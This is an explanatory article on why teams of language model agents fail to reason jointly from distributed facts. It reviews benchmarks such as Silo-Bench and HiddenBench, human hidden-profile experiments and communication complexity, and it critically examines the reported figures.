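# Exchanging information without integrating it: how language models fail to reason jointly from distributed facts

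## What is the difference between exchanging information and integrating it?

A language model agent is a running copy of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with its own instructions, data and message history. Developers often have several agents work on one problem and message each other. Information is distributed when each agent holds only some of the relevant facts and none holds enough to answer alone. The agents then have to exchange information, so that facts held by one reach the others. At least one agent also has to integrate what it received by deriving the answer that the facts jointly support, which a team can fail to do even when it exchanges information well.

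Suppose agent A holds the numbers 41 and 40, agent B holds 39 and 8, and agent C holds 12 and 17. C must answer for the team by naming the third-largest number, which is 39. If each agent announces only its largest number, the team hears 41, 39 and 17, and C answers 17. A could have answered correctly because it also holds the missing 40. Sending all six numbers removes this problem, but C can still miscount.

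The failure can happen at several stages, and in this example every one of them can produce the same wrong answer, 17.

| Stage | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | A mentions 41 and never mentions 40. |
| Content of the message | The agents agree to send only their largest numbers, and all of them do so. |
| Understanding | A sends "41, 40", and C takes the second number as a correction of the first. |
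| Retention | C reads all six numbers but later works from a summary that omits 40. |
| Integration | C has all six numbers in view and skips 40 while sorting them. |

The boundary between the first two rows is not sharp, since A keeps back 40 in both, but they need different fixes. In the first, A has to share the 40. In the second, A has already sent everything the agreed format allows, so the format has to change.

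An observer who sees only the answer 17 cannot tell which row applies. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) makes the same point about experiments on teams of agents: a bad prediction may mean that the messages left out something essential, that nobody sent the relevant evidence, or that the receiver misused it. Correct answers can also mislead. If the three agents had happened to hold one each of 41, 40 and 39, the rule of sending only the largest number would have worked, and the team would have looked competent. To locate a failure, researchers need the messages as well as the answers, and preferably an experiment that repairs only one stage.

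### Rounds, context windows and divided data

In most of these experiments the agents communicate in rounds. In *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), all agents act at once in each round, and each message can be read at the start of the next round. An agent that asks a question therefore gets the reply two rounds later at the earliest. If C asks A in round 1 whether it has a second large number, A reads the question in round 2 and C reads the reply in round 3. If C submits its final answer in round 2, it never sees the reply, because the software does not activate it again. Other researchers have the agents take turns in a single conversation, where each agent reads everything said so far before adding a message.

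The model keeps nothing between turns. The software feeds it the instructions, the data and the earlier messages again each turn, and all of this has to fit in the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The models Liu and colleagues tested have windows of 128,000 tokens, and some other models accept millions.

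Data may be divided among agents because the full text is too long for any one agent's context window. Dividing it can also reduce computation, since a standard language model compares every token with every other, and doubling the text roughly quadruples that part of the work. Liu and colleagues also report that models tend to lose track of material in the middle of a long input. Sometimes the data arrive already divided. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) describes a team of agents that diagnoses a system failure. One agent watches network logs, another watches hardware sensors and a third watches software exceptions, so each has part of the evidence about the cause.

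### Why every study needs a full-information baseline

Before blaming teamwork for a wrong answer, a researcher has to know whether the model could have solved the problem with all the facts. The full-information baseline measures this as the accuracy of one agent that receives every fact from the start. In the number problem, the researcher would show all six numbers to a single copy of the model. If that copy also answers 17, dividing the numbers may have done no harm. If it nearly always answers 39 and the team does not, something went wrong in the exchange between the agents or in how they handled what they received.

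Liu and colleagues turn the comparison into a figure for the share of single-agent performance that a team loses:

relative coordination cost = 1 − (team success rate ÷ single-agent success rate)

One of their results shows why a team's success rate should be measured relative to that of a single agent with all the data. On the simplest group of tasks, teams of 100 agents running GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had a success rate of 10%. A single agent with all the data reached only 20%, so 80 of the 90 percentage points the teams missed can't be attributed to dividing the data. The remaining 10 points are a loss of half the single agent's success rate.

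The baseline also limits what researchers can test, because they can run it only on problems that fit into one context window. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, an agent's share of the data averages about 312 tokens, so a hundred shares total about 31,000 tokens, well within each model's window. The experiments therefore mostly simulate having too much data for one agent, using data that one agent could have read. That is a reasonable compromise for a clean comparison, but success at this scale would not prove that a team can handle too much data for any single model.

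The baseline also does not identify the stage at which a team failed. A single agent reads the facts in one list, before it has formed a view and with no surrounding conversation. A team member receives them piecemeal, often after it has settled on an answer. Psychologists have found that this difference can have a very large effect, at least in people.

### Hidden profiles in human groups

Researchers were comparing groups with divided and complete information before language models existed. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. The strongest candidate had eight good points and four bad ones, each rival had four of each, and the remaining details were neutral. Some groups read the complete profiles, while in others each student read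 only part of them. In one version, each student saw two of the strongest candidate's good points and all four bad ones, along with all four of a rival's good points and only one of that rival's bad ones. Each student therefore had reason to prefer the rival, although the four together had all the information showing that the other candidate was better.

Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. The facts that every member has favour a wrong option, but the group can find the right one by pooling the private facts, each of which only one member has. This is a harder test than the number problem because a member has enough information to form a confident but mistaken opinion, whereas an agent that holds 12 and 17 obviously lacks information.

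Of the 18 groups in which everyone had read everything, 83% chose the strongest candidate, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided facts. In the version described above, discussion raised individual support for the misleading rival from 61% to 75%. The seven groups with divided facts that chose the strongest candidate are weak evidence that groups pooled their facts, since each included at least two students who favoured that candidate at the outset.

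Stasser and Titus explained the result with a biased sampling model. People mention only some of what they know, and a fact has more chances to come up when more people know it. Suppose each of four group members independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A private fact then has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact all four share has a chance of 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Members also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, which in a hidden profile is usually the wrong one.

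Many later studies repeated the finding. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a study of group decisions, Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies found groups eight times less likely to reach the best decision than when all members had all the information. But Myers (2018), in *Political Deliberation, Interest Conflict, and the Common Knowledge Effect*, found no sign that groups underused private facts in two experiments where the members' interests partly conflicted. In most hidden-profile experiments, all members have the same goal, as do the agents in the two benchmarks above.

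Psychologists have disagreed about the cause for decades, and their disagreement resembles the one about language models. Stasser and Titus inferred what the groups had discussed from what members could recall before and after the discussion, which cannot distinguish a fact that nobody mentioned from one that somebody mentioned to no effect. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found evidence that disclosure was the bottleneck. Their three-person groups had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award, and the quality of the decision depended only on how much private information the group discussed.

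In *The Common Knowledge Effect*, Gigone and Hastie (1993) asked groups of three to estimate students' course grades from short descriptions. Facts that all three members held influenced the group's estimate more than facts that only one member held, which is called the common-knowledge effect. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for each member's estimate before the discussion. Shared facts seem to have influenced the group by shaping all three members' private opinions, which the group then combined. The group estimates were no more accurate than the average of the members' estimates.

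The clearest evidence that people can fail to integrate information even after it has been disclosed comes from *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2010). In the second experiment, participants chose the best of three applicants for a professorship. Most worked alone, so nobody could withhold information from them.

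| What participants received | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| One complete list | 87% |
| Three partial lists at once | 78% |
| One misleading partial list, then a request for a preference, then the other two lists | 25% |
| One partial list per person, followed by a real discussion in groups of three | 7% |

People in the second and third rows had the same facts, but those in the third had committed to a preference before seeing all of them, and three-quarters then chose wrongly. Each condition had only 15 to 18 individuals or groups, and the gap between 25% and 7% was not statistically significant. The drop from 78% to 25% was significant, which means that full disclosure is not enough, at least among people, to ensure the right choice in a hidden-profile decision.

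### The least that a team has to say

In computer science, communication complexity is the study of how few bits parties can exchange and still compute a function when each holds part of the input. Liu and colleagues, who trace the field to a 1979 paper by Andrew Yao, use it to grade their tasks by how much communication each one requires.

Finding the third-largest number takes little communication. Even if each of the three agents has a thousand numbers, all different, each needs to report only its own top three. Any other number is smaller than at least three held by the same agent, so it cannot be third overall. The agents can therefore find the answer by sharing nine of the three thousand numbers. The earlier rule failed because each agent passed on only one number, while the problem can require up to three.

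Who speaks first can matter just as much. In an example from Chu and Shen, one agent has a table of K yes-or-no entries, and another knows which entry the team needs. If the agent with the table must send a single message without knowing the question, a reliable answer takes on the order of K bits. If the other agent asks first, the question takes log₂ K bits, rounded up, and the reply takes one. For a table of 1,024 entries, asking first takes 11 bits in total, instead of on the order of a thousand.

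These minimums assume that the parties compute perfectly. The theory counts the bits sent but not the reasoning at either end, so it can show that a message was too short for the task, but it cannot predict whether a language model will correctly use a message that was long enough. Chu and Shen observe that a shorter message can even leave its reader with more work.

### Where the dispute lies

Two of the main benchmarks for teams of language model agents have led to opposite conclusions about whether the agents fail mainly at disclosing information or at integrating it. Liu and colleagues, whose Silo-Bench tasks are exact computations on divided data, conclude that agents "often acquire sufficient information but cannot integrate it". Li and colleagues, who built HiddenBench from hidden profiles, conclude that "the failure lies in surfacing information, not reasoning over it".

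## Do teams of models that communicate well compute the right answer?

Most of the teams that Liu and colleagues tested did not compute the right answer. Their benchmark, Silo-Bench, splits the data for each of 30 computing tasks evenly among 2 to 100 agents. Teams running DeepSeek-V3.1, the strongest of the three open models in the study, averaged a success rate of 36.9%. Teams running GPT-OSS-120B averaged 16.9%, and those running Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B averaged 8.2%.

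The agents nevertheless sent many messages, mostly to sensible recipients in the runs that Liu and colleagues mapped in detail. The researchers call this contrast between active communication and low scores the "Communication-Reasoning Gap" and attribute the wrong answers to poor integration. There is little doubt about the low scores, but the explanation is weaker because in many runs agents submitted an answer before collecting enough data.

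### The tasks

Each task resembles a programming exercise. A program generates random data and computes the exact answer, so nobody has to judge the result. Liu and colleagues divided the tasks into three levels of ten by how much the agents need to communicate. Suppose agent A holds 3 and 5, B holds 2 and 4, and C holds 1 and 6.

| Level | Example | What the agents need to pass on |
|---|---|---|
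| I, aggregation | Find the largest number: 6 | Each agent reports its largest number to one agent, which announces the answer. |
| II, mesh network | Find the running totals: 3, 8, 10, 14, 15, 21 | A tells B that its numbers add up to 8, and B tells C that the total so far is 14. |
| III, global shuffle | Sort all the numbers: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Every agent has to submit the whole list, so every number has to reach every agent. |

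Each team communicates in one of three ways. With direct messages, an agent picks a recipient for each message. With broadcast, every message goes to the whole team. With shared files, the agents write to and read from a common store and never address each other. A run lasts at most 100 rounds.

No agent starts out in charge. The instructions describe the task, list the available actions and include a warning that no single agent has enough information. They also include strategy hints, such as setting up a coordinator or exchanging data with neighbours.

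Liu and colleagues tested three models on 30 tasks, with six team sizes and three ways of communicating, and ran each of the 1,620 combinations once. Because the models' output is partly random, a second run could have given a different result. Averages over hundreds of runs are still fairly reliable, but a gap of two or three percentage points is little evidence of a real difference.

### The four measures

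The success rate of a run is the share of agents that submit the correct answer:

success rate = agents with the correct answer ÷ all agents

Liu and colleagues call a run successful only if every agent is right, but their averages evidently use the share of agents that are right. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 99% when its agents had to compute an average by broadcast, with one run at each of six team sizes. All-or-nothing scoring of six runs could produce 83% or 100%, but nothing in between. The overall figure of 36.9% therefore means that about 37% of a team's agents were right on average, and that the whole team was right in at most that share of runs.

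The partial correctness score gives credit for near misses. On Level I, it is the share of agents whose answer falls within a tolerance of the true value. On Level II, it is the share of correct entries in each agent's own segment. On Level III, it is the length of the longest correctly ordered subsequence divided by the length of the full list. An agent that submits 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6 has a success rate of zero but a partial score of 5/6 (83%), because 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 appear in the right order.

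Communication density relates the number of messages to the number of possible sender-recipient pairs in a team of N agents:

communication density = messages sent ÷ (N × (N − 1))

Three agents form six such pairs, so six messages give a density of 1. The density of DeepSeek-V3.1's teams fell from 2.80 with two agents to 0.14 with 100, and Liu and colleagues remark that the agents interacted less just when they needed to interact more. The drop is partly an effect of the formula, since the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the team size. Multiplying the density by N − 1 gives the messages per agent, which rose from about 3 in a team of two to about 14 in a team of 100. Most of that rise came before teams reached 20 agents, and from 20 upward agents sent an average of 12 to 14 messages each.

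Fourteen messages can be enough for an agent with 99 teammates. If 99 agents each send their data to a coordinator and the coordinator replies to each of them, everybody can have the answer after 198 messages, at a density of 0.02. Density measures how much agents communicate, and it is a poor indicator of whether the right facts arrived.

The fourth measure is the relative coordination cost, the share of single-agent performance that a team loses. On Level III, with the data of ten agents, a single agent succeeded 60% of the time and the team 9%, so the team lost 1 − 9/60 = 0.85, or 85%, of single-agent performance.

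### What the teams achieved

Success fell at each level for all three models.

| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 62.0% | 35.1% | 11.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.4% | 14.5% | 8.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 20.7% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 8.2% |

Success also fell with team size. DeepSeek-V3.1's average dropped from 61.2% with two agents to 18.1% with 100. On Level I, 40.6% of its agents still answered correctly in teams of 100. On Level III, success fell from 36.2% in teams of two to zero in teams of 50 and 100.

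Communication needs do not account for all of the variation. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 100% on counting votes and 6.1% on computing a checksum, although both are Level I tasks in which each agent can reduce its data to a short summary. Seven of the 30 tasks had a success rate of zero at every team size and with every way of communicating. One of these is computing a moving average, a Level II task in which each agent needs only a few numbers from its neighbours. Even teams of two always failed at it, so team size cannot be the reason. The agents may have been unable to do the calculation at all, but the published single-agent scores are averages over whole levels, so they don't show whether this is true of any one task.

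The best way to communicate depended on the model. DeepSeek-V3.1 did about equally well with broadcast (40.4%) and direct messages (38.9%), and worse with shared files (31.5%). GPT-OSS-120B (20.3%) and Qwen3 (10.5%) both did best with direct messages.

GPT-OSS-120B's low scores on Silo-Bench may be partly due to difficulty sending messages rather than poor reasoning. In *CypherMAS* (2026), a benchmark of how reliably agents route messages, both GPT-OSS models failed almost completely because they could not send several messages in one step. An agent that received two requests dealt with one and dropped the other, and the team deadlocked. This limitation can't have been crippling on Silo-Bench, because GPT-OSS-120B did best there with direct messages, the method that requires sending the most separate messages, and its agents averaged more than two messages for every sender-recipient pair.

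Liu and colleagues also mapped who wrote to whom in three runs with 20 DeepSeek-V3.1 agents that used direct messages. When the agents had to find the largest number, they sent nearly all their messages to Agent 0, which became the coordinator without anyone appointing it. For running totals, they mostly wrote to their neighbours, though some also wrote to agents that had no use for the data. When they had to sort, nearly every agent wrote to nearly every other, and a few sent far more messages than the rest. These patterns roughly suit the tasks, but they are less surprising given the hints in the instructions, and three runs of the best model are weak evidence that agents in general communicate well.

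Qwen3's teams are a clear exception. With two agents their density was 0.54, or 1.08 messages per run between them. If the answer depends on both halves of the data, each agent has to hear from the other at least once before both can answer reliably, which takes two messages. Many of these teams must have failed because the agents hardly communicated.

### Three kinds of failure

To find out what went wrong, Liu and colleagues used software rules to label the logs of individual runs, and two people then reviewed a selection. There were three possible labels, and a run could receive more than one.

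Premature submission means that an agent answered before it had heard from as many teammates as the task requires. In one 100-agent run, the team had to compute an XOR checksum, which combines all the numbers bit by bit. Agent 77 submitted 208 after receiving data from only 28 agents, but the correct result was 114. Leaving out any nonzero number changes a checksum, whereas an agent looking for the largest number can miss most of the data and still be right by luck.

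Consensus failure means that the agents submitted different answers. Another team of 100 submitted 12 different checksums, with 86 agents agreeing on 146 and the rest giving values between 42 and 238. The 86 were probably wrong too. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 17%, 0% and 2% on this task with the three ways of communicating, and a run in which 86% of agents were right would alone have added 14 points to one of those averages. Such a run could only have counted toward the 17% average, but one perfect run and five complete failures would give almost exactly that figure.

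This label describes a symptom, disagreement between agents, which can arise because some of them lack data or because some miscalculated. A single dissenter is enough to trigger the label, so it becomes more likely as the team grows. If each of 100 agents independently had a 99% chance of being right, all of them would be right in only 37% of runs.

An agent makes a computation error when it answers incorrectly even though, according to the log, it received all the data it needed. In a task to count the numbers within a given range, Agent 10 had complete data from every teammate but submitted 619 instead of the correct count, 620.

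The published table lists 153 successful runs as 50.8% of the total, which implies 301 runs. The other percentages also fit that total, so they are shares of all the labelled runs and understate how common each problem was among the 148 that failed.

| Label | Runs | Share of all 301 runs | Share of the 148 failed runs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature submission | 112 | 37.2% | 75.7% |
| Consensus failure | 90 | 29.9% | 60.8% |
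| Computation error | 86 | 28.6% | 58.1% |

The last column gives upper limits because a few successful runs seem to have received labels as well. According to the published overlaps, 67 runs combined consensus failure with premature submission and 52 combined it with computation error. That makes 119, but only 90 runs had a consensus failure, so at least 29 runs must have had all three labels. Adding up the three labels, subtracting the pairwise overlaps and adding back those 29 gives

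112 + 90 + 86 − 67 − 45 − 52 + 29 = 153

So at least 153 runs had a label, five more than the number that failed, which means at least five successful runs were labeled. In some of these, agents may have submitted too early and happened to be right. Others may come from tasks such as running totals, where the instructions ask each agent for its own portion. Correct answers then differ between agents, so a rule that flags any difference would flag a perfect run.

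The 301 runs were also unusually successful. Half of them succeeded, while even the best model averaged only 36.9% across the whole benchmark, so the other 1,319 runs could have a different mix of failures.

### Is integration the bottleneck?

Liu and colleagues rely heavily on the difference between the partial correctness score and the success rate. On Level I, DeepSeek-V3.1 had a partial score of 88.0% and a success rate of 62.0%. They take this 26-point gap as a sign that the agents held nearly all the information they needed and failed at the last step. But the partial score is based only on the agents' answers, not on which facts they received. An agent that averages the data of only 90 out of 100 teammates may well land within the tolerance.

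The same problem affects the hardest tasks. On Level III, teams of 50 or more agents had a success rate of zero and partial scores between 8% and 16%. Liu and colleagues interpret these scores as a sign that the agents had partial information but could not synthesize it. Suppose the task is to sort 100 different numbers. An agent that receives only 16 of them and sorts those perfectly has a partial score of 16%. An agent that receives all 100 and submits them in random order will score about the same, because a shuffled list of that length typically contains about 16 numbers that ascend from left to right, though not necessarily next to each other. We therefore can't tell from the score whether an agent lacked data or failed to use the data it had.

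The partial scores are also inconsistent. The main results table gives DeepSeek-V3.1 an overall average of 47.1%, but its scores on the three levels average 58.5%. Each level contains the same number of runs, so the two figures should agree. The overall gap between partial and full success is about 10 points using the first figure and 22 using the second. Both the preprint and the published version contain this discrepancy.

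Computation errors are better evidence, because the label is applied only when the log proves that the data arrived. They occurred in 86 runs, but in 45 of those at least one agent also submitted prematurely. The other 41 make up at most 28% of the failed runs. Integration failures are clearly real and fairly common, but these figures do not show that they are the main cause of failure.

Data can be wrong even when their delivery is confirmed. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes a Silo-Bench run in which four agents had to count how often the word "delta" occurred in their combined lists. Agent 2 reported two occurrences when its list contained one. The agents kept repeating their counts without showing the words they had counted, and all four answered 18 instead of the correct 5.

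One miscount cannot account for the difference between 5 and 18, so the team must have made other mistakes too. But nobody could have corrected Agent 2's count without seeing its list. After additional training, an agent in the same task also miscounted its own words, reporting zero, but it posted its list as well. A teammate saw two occurrences of "delta" in the list and arrived at the correct total. In the first run, an agent could have heard from every teammate and still been unable to get the right answer, because one of the messages contained a wrong count.

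Premature submission, the most frequent label, means that an agent submitted its answer before gathering enough information. Liu and colleagues count this as a reasoning failure because the agent misjudged whether it had enough. That is defensible, since deciding when to stop collecting takes reasoning, but it is a different skill from combining facts that have arrived and calls for a different remedy. An agent that stops after hearing from 28 teammates needs to wait or ask, and better arithmetic won't help it. On this reading, Silo-Bench is compatible with the HiddenBench researchers' view that agents often fail to bring the facts out.

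The comparison between ways of communicating does not settle the question either. Liu and colleagues argue that teams did worse with shared files than with broadcast even though they exchanged similar amounts of information, which would place the bottleneck in reasoning about shared data. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 fits this pattern. GPT-OSS-120B scored 16.0% with shared files and 14.4% with broadcast, and Qwen3 scored 9.5% with shared files and 4.5% with broadcast. Shared files can also lose information, because if two agents write to the same file at once, the later version replaces the earlier one, and a fact that an agent disclosed can disappear before anyone reads it.

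A small follow-up experiment suggests that organization matters too. Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.1 teams that communicated by direct message an extra round to discuss strategy before exchanging data. Success rose from 39.9% to 47.2% on Level II and from 11.5% to 17.8% on Level III. The model's ability to calculate was the same in both conditions, so the gain presumably came from better organization. Most of the failures remained, and the researchers conclude that the limitation is real and not a result of their instructions. They are probably right, but the limitation could still be in organizing the work, which would produce the same failures.

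They also found that teams in which a leader emerged did worse. They counted an agent as a leader if it received more than 1.5 times the average number of messages. On Level III, teams with a leader never succeeded, while teams without one succeeded 33.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that the volume of data overwhelmed the leader. This is plausible, and it would be an integration failure, since one agent would be trying to sort everything the others send it. However, the comparison combines large and small teams. Large teams almost never succeed on Level III anyway, so if leaders emerge more often in large teams, the same numbers could appear even if leaders do no harm.

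### How much of the loss comes from teamwork?

Working as a team accounts for only part of the decline, because a single agent given all the data also does worse as the data grow. On Level I, its success rate fell from 96.7% with the data of two agents to the 20% mentioned earlier with the data of 100. On Level III, it fell from 80% to 10% over the same range.

Liu and colleagues argue that teams fail because of coordination rather than task difficulty. They point out that the single agent does only about 15 points worse on Level III than on Level I, which shows that Level III tasks are not much harder in themselves. This comparison does not address the effect of team size, however. Larger teams also have more data to process, and the single agent's success rate falls by 70 points or more between the smallest and the largest problems.

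Measured in percentage points, the loss from teamwork is greatest in teams of moderate size. These are the figures for Level III:

| Agents' worth of data | Single agent | Team | Difference | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.0% | 41.0% | 39 points | 48.8% |
| 5 | 73.3% | 22.0% | 51 points | 70.0% |
| 10 | 60.0% | 9.0% | 51 points | 85.0% |
| 20 | 43.3% | 7.0% | 36 points | 83.8% |
| 50 | 26.7% | 0.0% | 27 points | 100% |
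| 100 | 10.0% | 0.0% | 10 points | 100% |

With 100 agents, the relative cost of 100% reflects a drop of only 10 percentage points, from 10% for a single agent to zero for the team. The single-agent figures are all multiples of 1/30, which suggests 30 runs each, so 10% would be three successes. The rows for two to ten agents are far more informative, because a single agent could usually do the task there and the team usually could not.

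It is unclear which model these numbers describe. Liu and colleagues label the table as GPT-OSS-120B, but the team results don't match that model's results elsewhere in the paper. For teams of two, the success rates in this table average 61.7% across the three levels. For teams of the same size, the main results table gives 34.4% for GPT-OSS-120B and 61.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

A mix-up of model names would not explain the mismatch. For teams of 100, the table's average is 5.0%, which is close to GPT-OSS-120B's 6.4% and far from DeepSeek-V3.1's 18.1%. GPT-OSS-120B also did not reach the table's averages with any one of the three ways of communicating. The mismatch appears in both the preprint and the published version.

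Teams do worse than a single agent wherever the error lies, but the size of the gap is uncertain. If the single-agent scores do belong to GPT-OSS-120B and the main table is right about its teams, then teams of two lost 61% of single-agent performance, about twice the 31% that the coordination cost table implies. We can't say precisely how the loss grows with team size until the figures are corrected.

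### Twenty agents and one sorting task

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When 20 Agents Fail to Sort*, studied a single problem, sorting. Five of the seven researchers also worked on Silo-Bench, so the study is not an independent check on that work. In their benchmark, MAS-Bench, each agent sees one segment of a sequence of integers, and the team has to put the whole sequence in order. The agents communicate by broadcast, direct messages or a shared store, as in Silo-Bench.

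Sorting is a useful test because a single agent can easily sort a short list, so a team's failure on a small amount of data is hard to blame on the task. The researchers varied the number of agents and the kind of sequence. According to the *Responsible NLP Checklist* that accompanies the paper, they also repeated each setting and averaged the results, which reduces the effect of chance.

Success dropped sharply as teams grew. Yang and colleagues trace this to three persistent problems, which the six numbers from earlier can illustrate. The agents may have different views of what has been done, so that A believes C has already contributed its 1 and 6 while B is still waiting for them. They may follow different conventions. If A counts positions from zero and B counts from one, A will put the number 5 in position 4, and B will put the number 4 there. They may also stop at different times,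 so that A submits a list that C then changes.

Each of these can happen even when an agent is good at sorting. C can order any numbers it has and still submit the wrong list because it misunderstood what a position meant or worked from an outdated version.

Yang and colleagues propose a remedy called CAMOC, which changes how the agents work together in three ways. The agents consider their teammates' needs when they share information, exchange metadata about the whole problem early on, and verify the result before committing to it, which they do only once. The metadata could include how many numbers each agent holds and the smallest and largest values. If A reports two numbers between 3 and 5, B two between 2 and 4, and C two between 1 and 6, the agents can work out from the start that the final list must have six entries and run from 1 to 6. An agent that has only four numbers can then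 tell that it isn't finished, which Agent 77 failed to do in Silo-Bench.

CAMOC substantially improved success and efficiency with every way of communicating, and it helped most when agents worked through the shared store, where they are most exposed to outdated or overwritten data. CAMOC changes what agents share and when they submit, which should have made little difference if the teams had failed mainly because the models could not sort numbers in front of them. Some of the benefit may still come from easier integration, since an agent that knows how long the list should be can also catch its own sorting mistakes.

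## Do models share the decisive facts, and can they use them once shared?

In Li and colleagues' HiddenBench benchmark, agents often fail to share the decisive facts, but they nearly always answer correctly when the software shares the facts for them. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, teams averaged 30.1% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. These results are good evidence that agents fail to share facts, but weaker evidence that they integrate them well, because the tasks contain few facts and the researchers discarded most candidate tasks that a single model found hard.

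The figures below come from the paper's ICML 2026 version. Earlier drafts give different figures for some of the follow-up experiments.

### The evacuation task

In one task, four agents play the leaders of a village that has to evacuate before heavy rain returns. They can go to West City, East Town or North Hill.

| Who has the fact | Fact |
|---|---|
| All four agents | A bridge over the river leads to West City. |
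| All four agents | A tunnel leads to East Town. |
| All four agents | A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill. |
| All four agents | Hotels in West City are ready and have supplies. |
| All four agents | East Town offers shelter and volunteers. |
| All four agents | The school at North Hill is usable but lacks privacy. |
| All four agents | A mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. |
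| Agent A only | The river is just below the bridge. |
| Agent B only | A dam upstream is about to release water. |
| Agent C only | A supply truck was heading to the tunnel. |
| Agent D only | A massive fire blocks the supply truck. |

The seven shared facts make North Hill look like the worst choice. The four private facts rule out the other two places, but only when combined in pairs. A's and B's facts together mean the river will soon flood the bridge, and C's and D's together mean the fire has closed the tunnel. The driveway to North Hill is still open, so North Hill is the right answer.

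D has little reason to think its fact matters. Only C knows where the truck was going, so D sees no obvious connection between the fire and any of the three routes. D also doesn't know that the others are unaware of the fire, because nobody tells the agents that they have different information. If D stays silent, the tunnel still seems open and the team will probably choose East Town, even if the other three agents share everything they know.

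Each agent votes before the discussion. The agents then take turns speaking and vote again at the end. A team's accuracy is the share of its agents that vote for the right option.

### Building and filtering the tasks

Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from experiments with people, and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to generate the other 57. They instructed it to give each agent one private fact and to write shared facts that favour a particular wrong option, even when an agent adds its own private fact. Together, the private facts had to leave only one possible answer, and removing any one of them had to make the answer uncertain again.

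GPT-4.1 generated 200 candidate tasks and tried to solve each one without discussion, ten times with all the facts and ten times with the facts divided. The researchers kept the 57 tasks on which its accuracy was at least 80% with all the facts and at most 20% with the facts divided.

The tasks are small. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the benchmark, reports that the 65 tasks contain 250 shared and 253 private facts, an average of fewer than eight facts per task. Fifty-eight tasks have four agents and seven have three, so there are 253 agents, with an average of one private fact each. An agent that has heard every fact therefore needs to combine about eight sentences. Most of the generated tasks can presumably be solved by elimination, since the instructions recommended checking each option against each fact until only one option remained.

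### How the 15 models did

Teams running Gemini-2.5-Pro were the most accurate, reaching 67.1% after discussion. Gemini-2.5-Flash followed with 55.0%, and the smaller Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite reached 39.4%. Discussion barely changed the accuracy of GPT-5-Nano teams, which fell by 0.4 percentage points.

The average accuracy of 30.1% after discussion is slightly worse than guessing. Fifty-nine tasks have three options and six have four, so random guessing would be right about 33% of the time. Before discussion, the models scored much lower, between 8.2% and 21.7%, because the facts given to every agent favour a wrong option. Discussion helped most models, but on average only enough to offset those misleading facts.

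Li and colleagues found no reliable link between a model's accuracy as a single agent with all the facts and the accuracy of its teams. GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning was 75 points less accurate in teams than as a single agent, and the GPT-5 models were not much better in teams than the smaller and older GPT-4.1-Mini. The two abilities are not completely unrelated, however, since Gemini-2.5-Pro had both the best teams and the highest single-agent score, 98.1%.

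The filter may have put GPT-4.1 at a disadvantage. The researchers selected most of the tasks because GPT-4.1 got them wrong with divided facts, and another model may be less likely to choose the same wrong options. Before discussion, GPT-4.1 averages 8.2% accuracy over the 65 tasks, tied for the lowest of any model, while Gemini-2.5-Pro has the highest, 21.7%. That gap is too small to explain Gemini's lead after discussion, but it means the ranking partly reflects which model the researchers used to select the tasks.

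Larger groups did worse. GPT-4.1 teams reached 51.4% with three agents, 32.1% with four, 18.0% with five, 28.3% with six and 2.3% with seven. One likely reason is that each extra agent brings another private fact that the team needs. If every agent had an 80% chance of disclosing its fact, all the facts would come out in 41% of groups of four but only 21% of groups of seven. The exact decline is uncertain because each group size used different tasks, and groups of five, six and seven had only five tasks each.

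### People on the same tasks

Li and colleagues also recruited 96 people to discuss the three handwritten tasks in groups of four. They chatted online for 15 minutes and earned money for a correct answer, with a bonus if the whole group was right.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

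People were worse than GPT-4.1 at solving the tasks when given all the facts, but they gained more from discussion. They gained 26 of a possible 48 points (54%), while GPT-4.1 gained 22.5 of a possible 72.5 (31%). If the main limit on a group were its ability to reason from the complete facts, GPT-4.1 should have done better than people in the discussions too.

GPT-4.1 scored 73.3% when given all the facts, below the 80% that the researchers required for generated tasks. They did not apply that filter to their own three tasks. This matters for the next set of experiments, which used only those three.

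### Changing the instructions

The researchers tried several ways of making GPT-4.1 teams discuss the three handwritten tasks better.

| Change | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|
| None, 15 rounds | 23.3% |
| 5 rounds | 10.8% |
| 20 rounds | 13.3% |
| Asking agents to reason step by step | 22.2% |
| Telling agents that their information differs | 36.7% |
| Telling agents to share all their information | 46.7% |
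| Telling one of the four agents to dissent | 49.2% |
| For comparison: one agent with all the facts | 73.3% |

Telling the agents to share doubled their accuracy, while asking for more reasoning had no effect, as one would expect if their main problem were failing to share what they knew. Li and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell after 15 rounds because long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus, but the margins of error for 15 and 20 rounds overlap.

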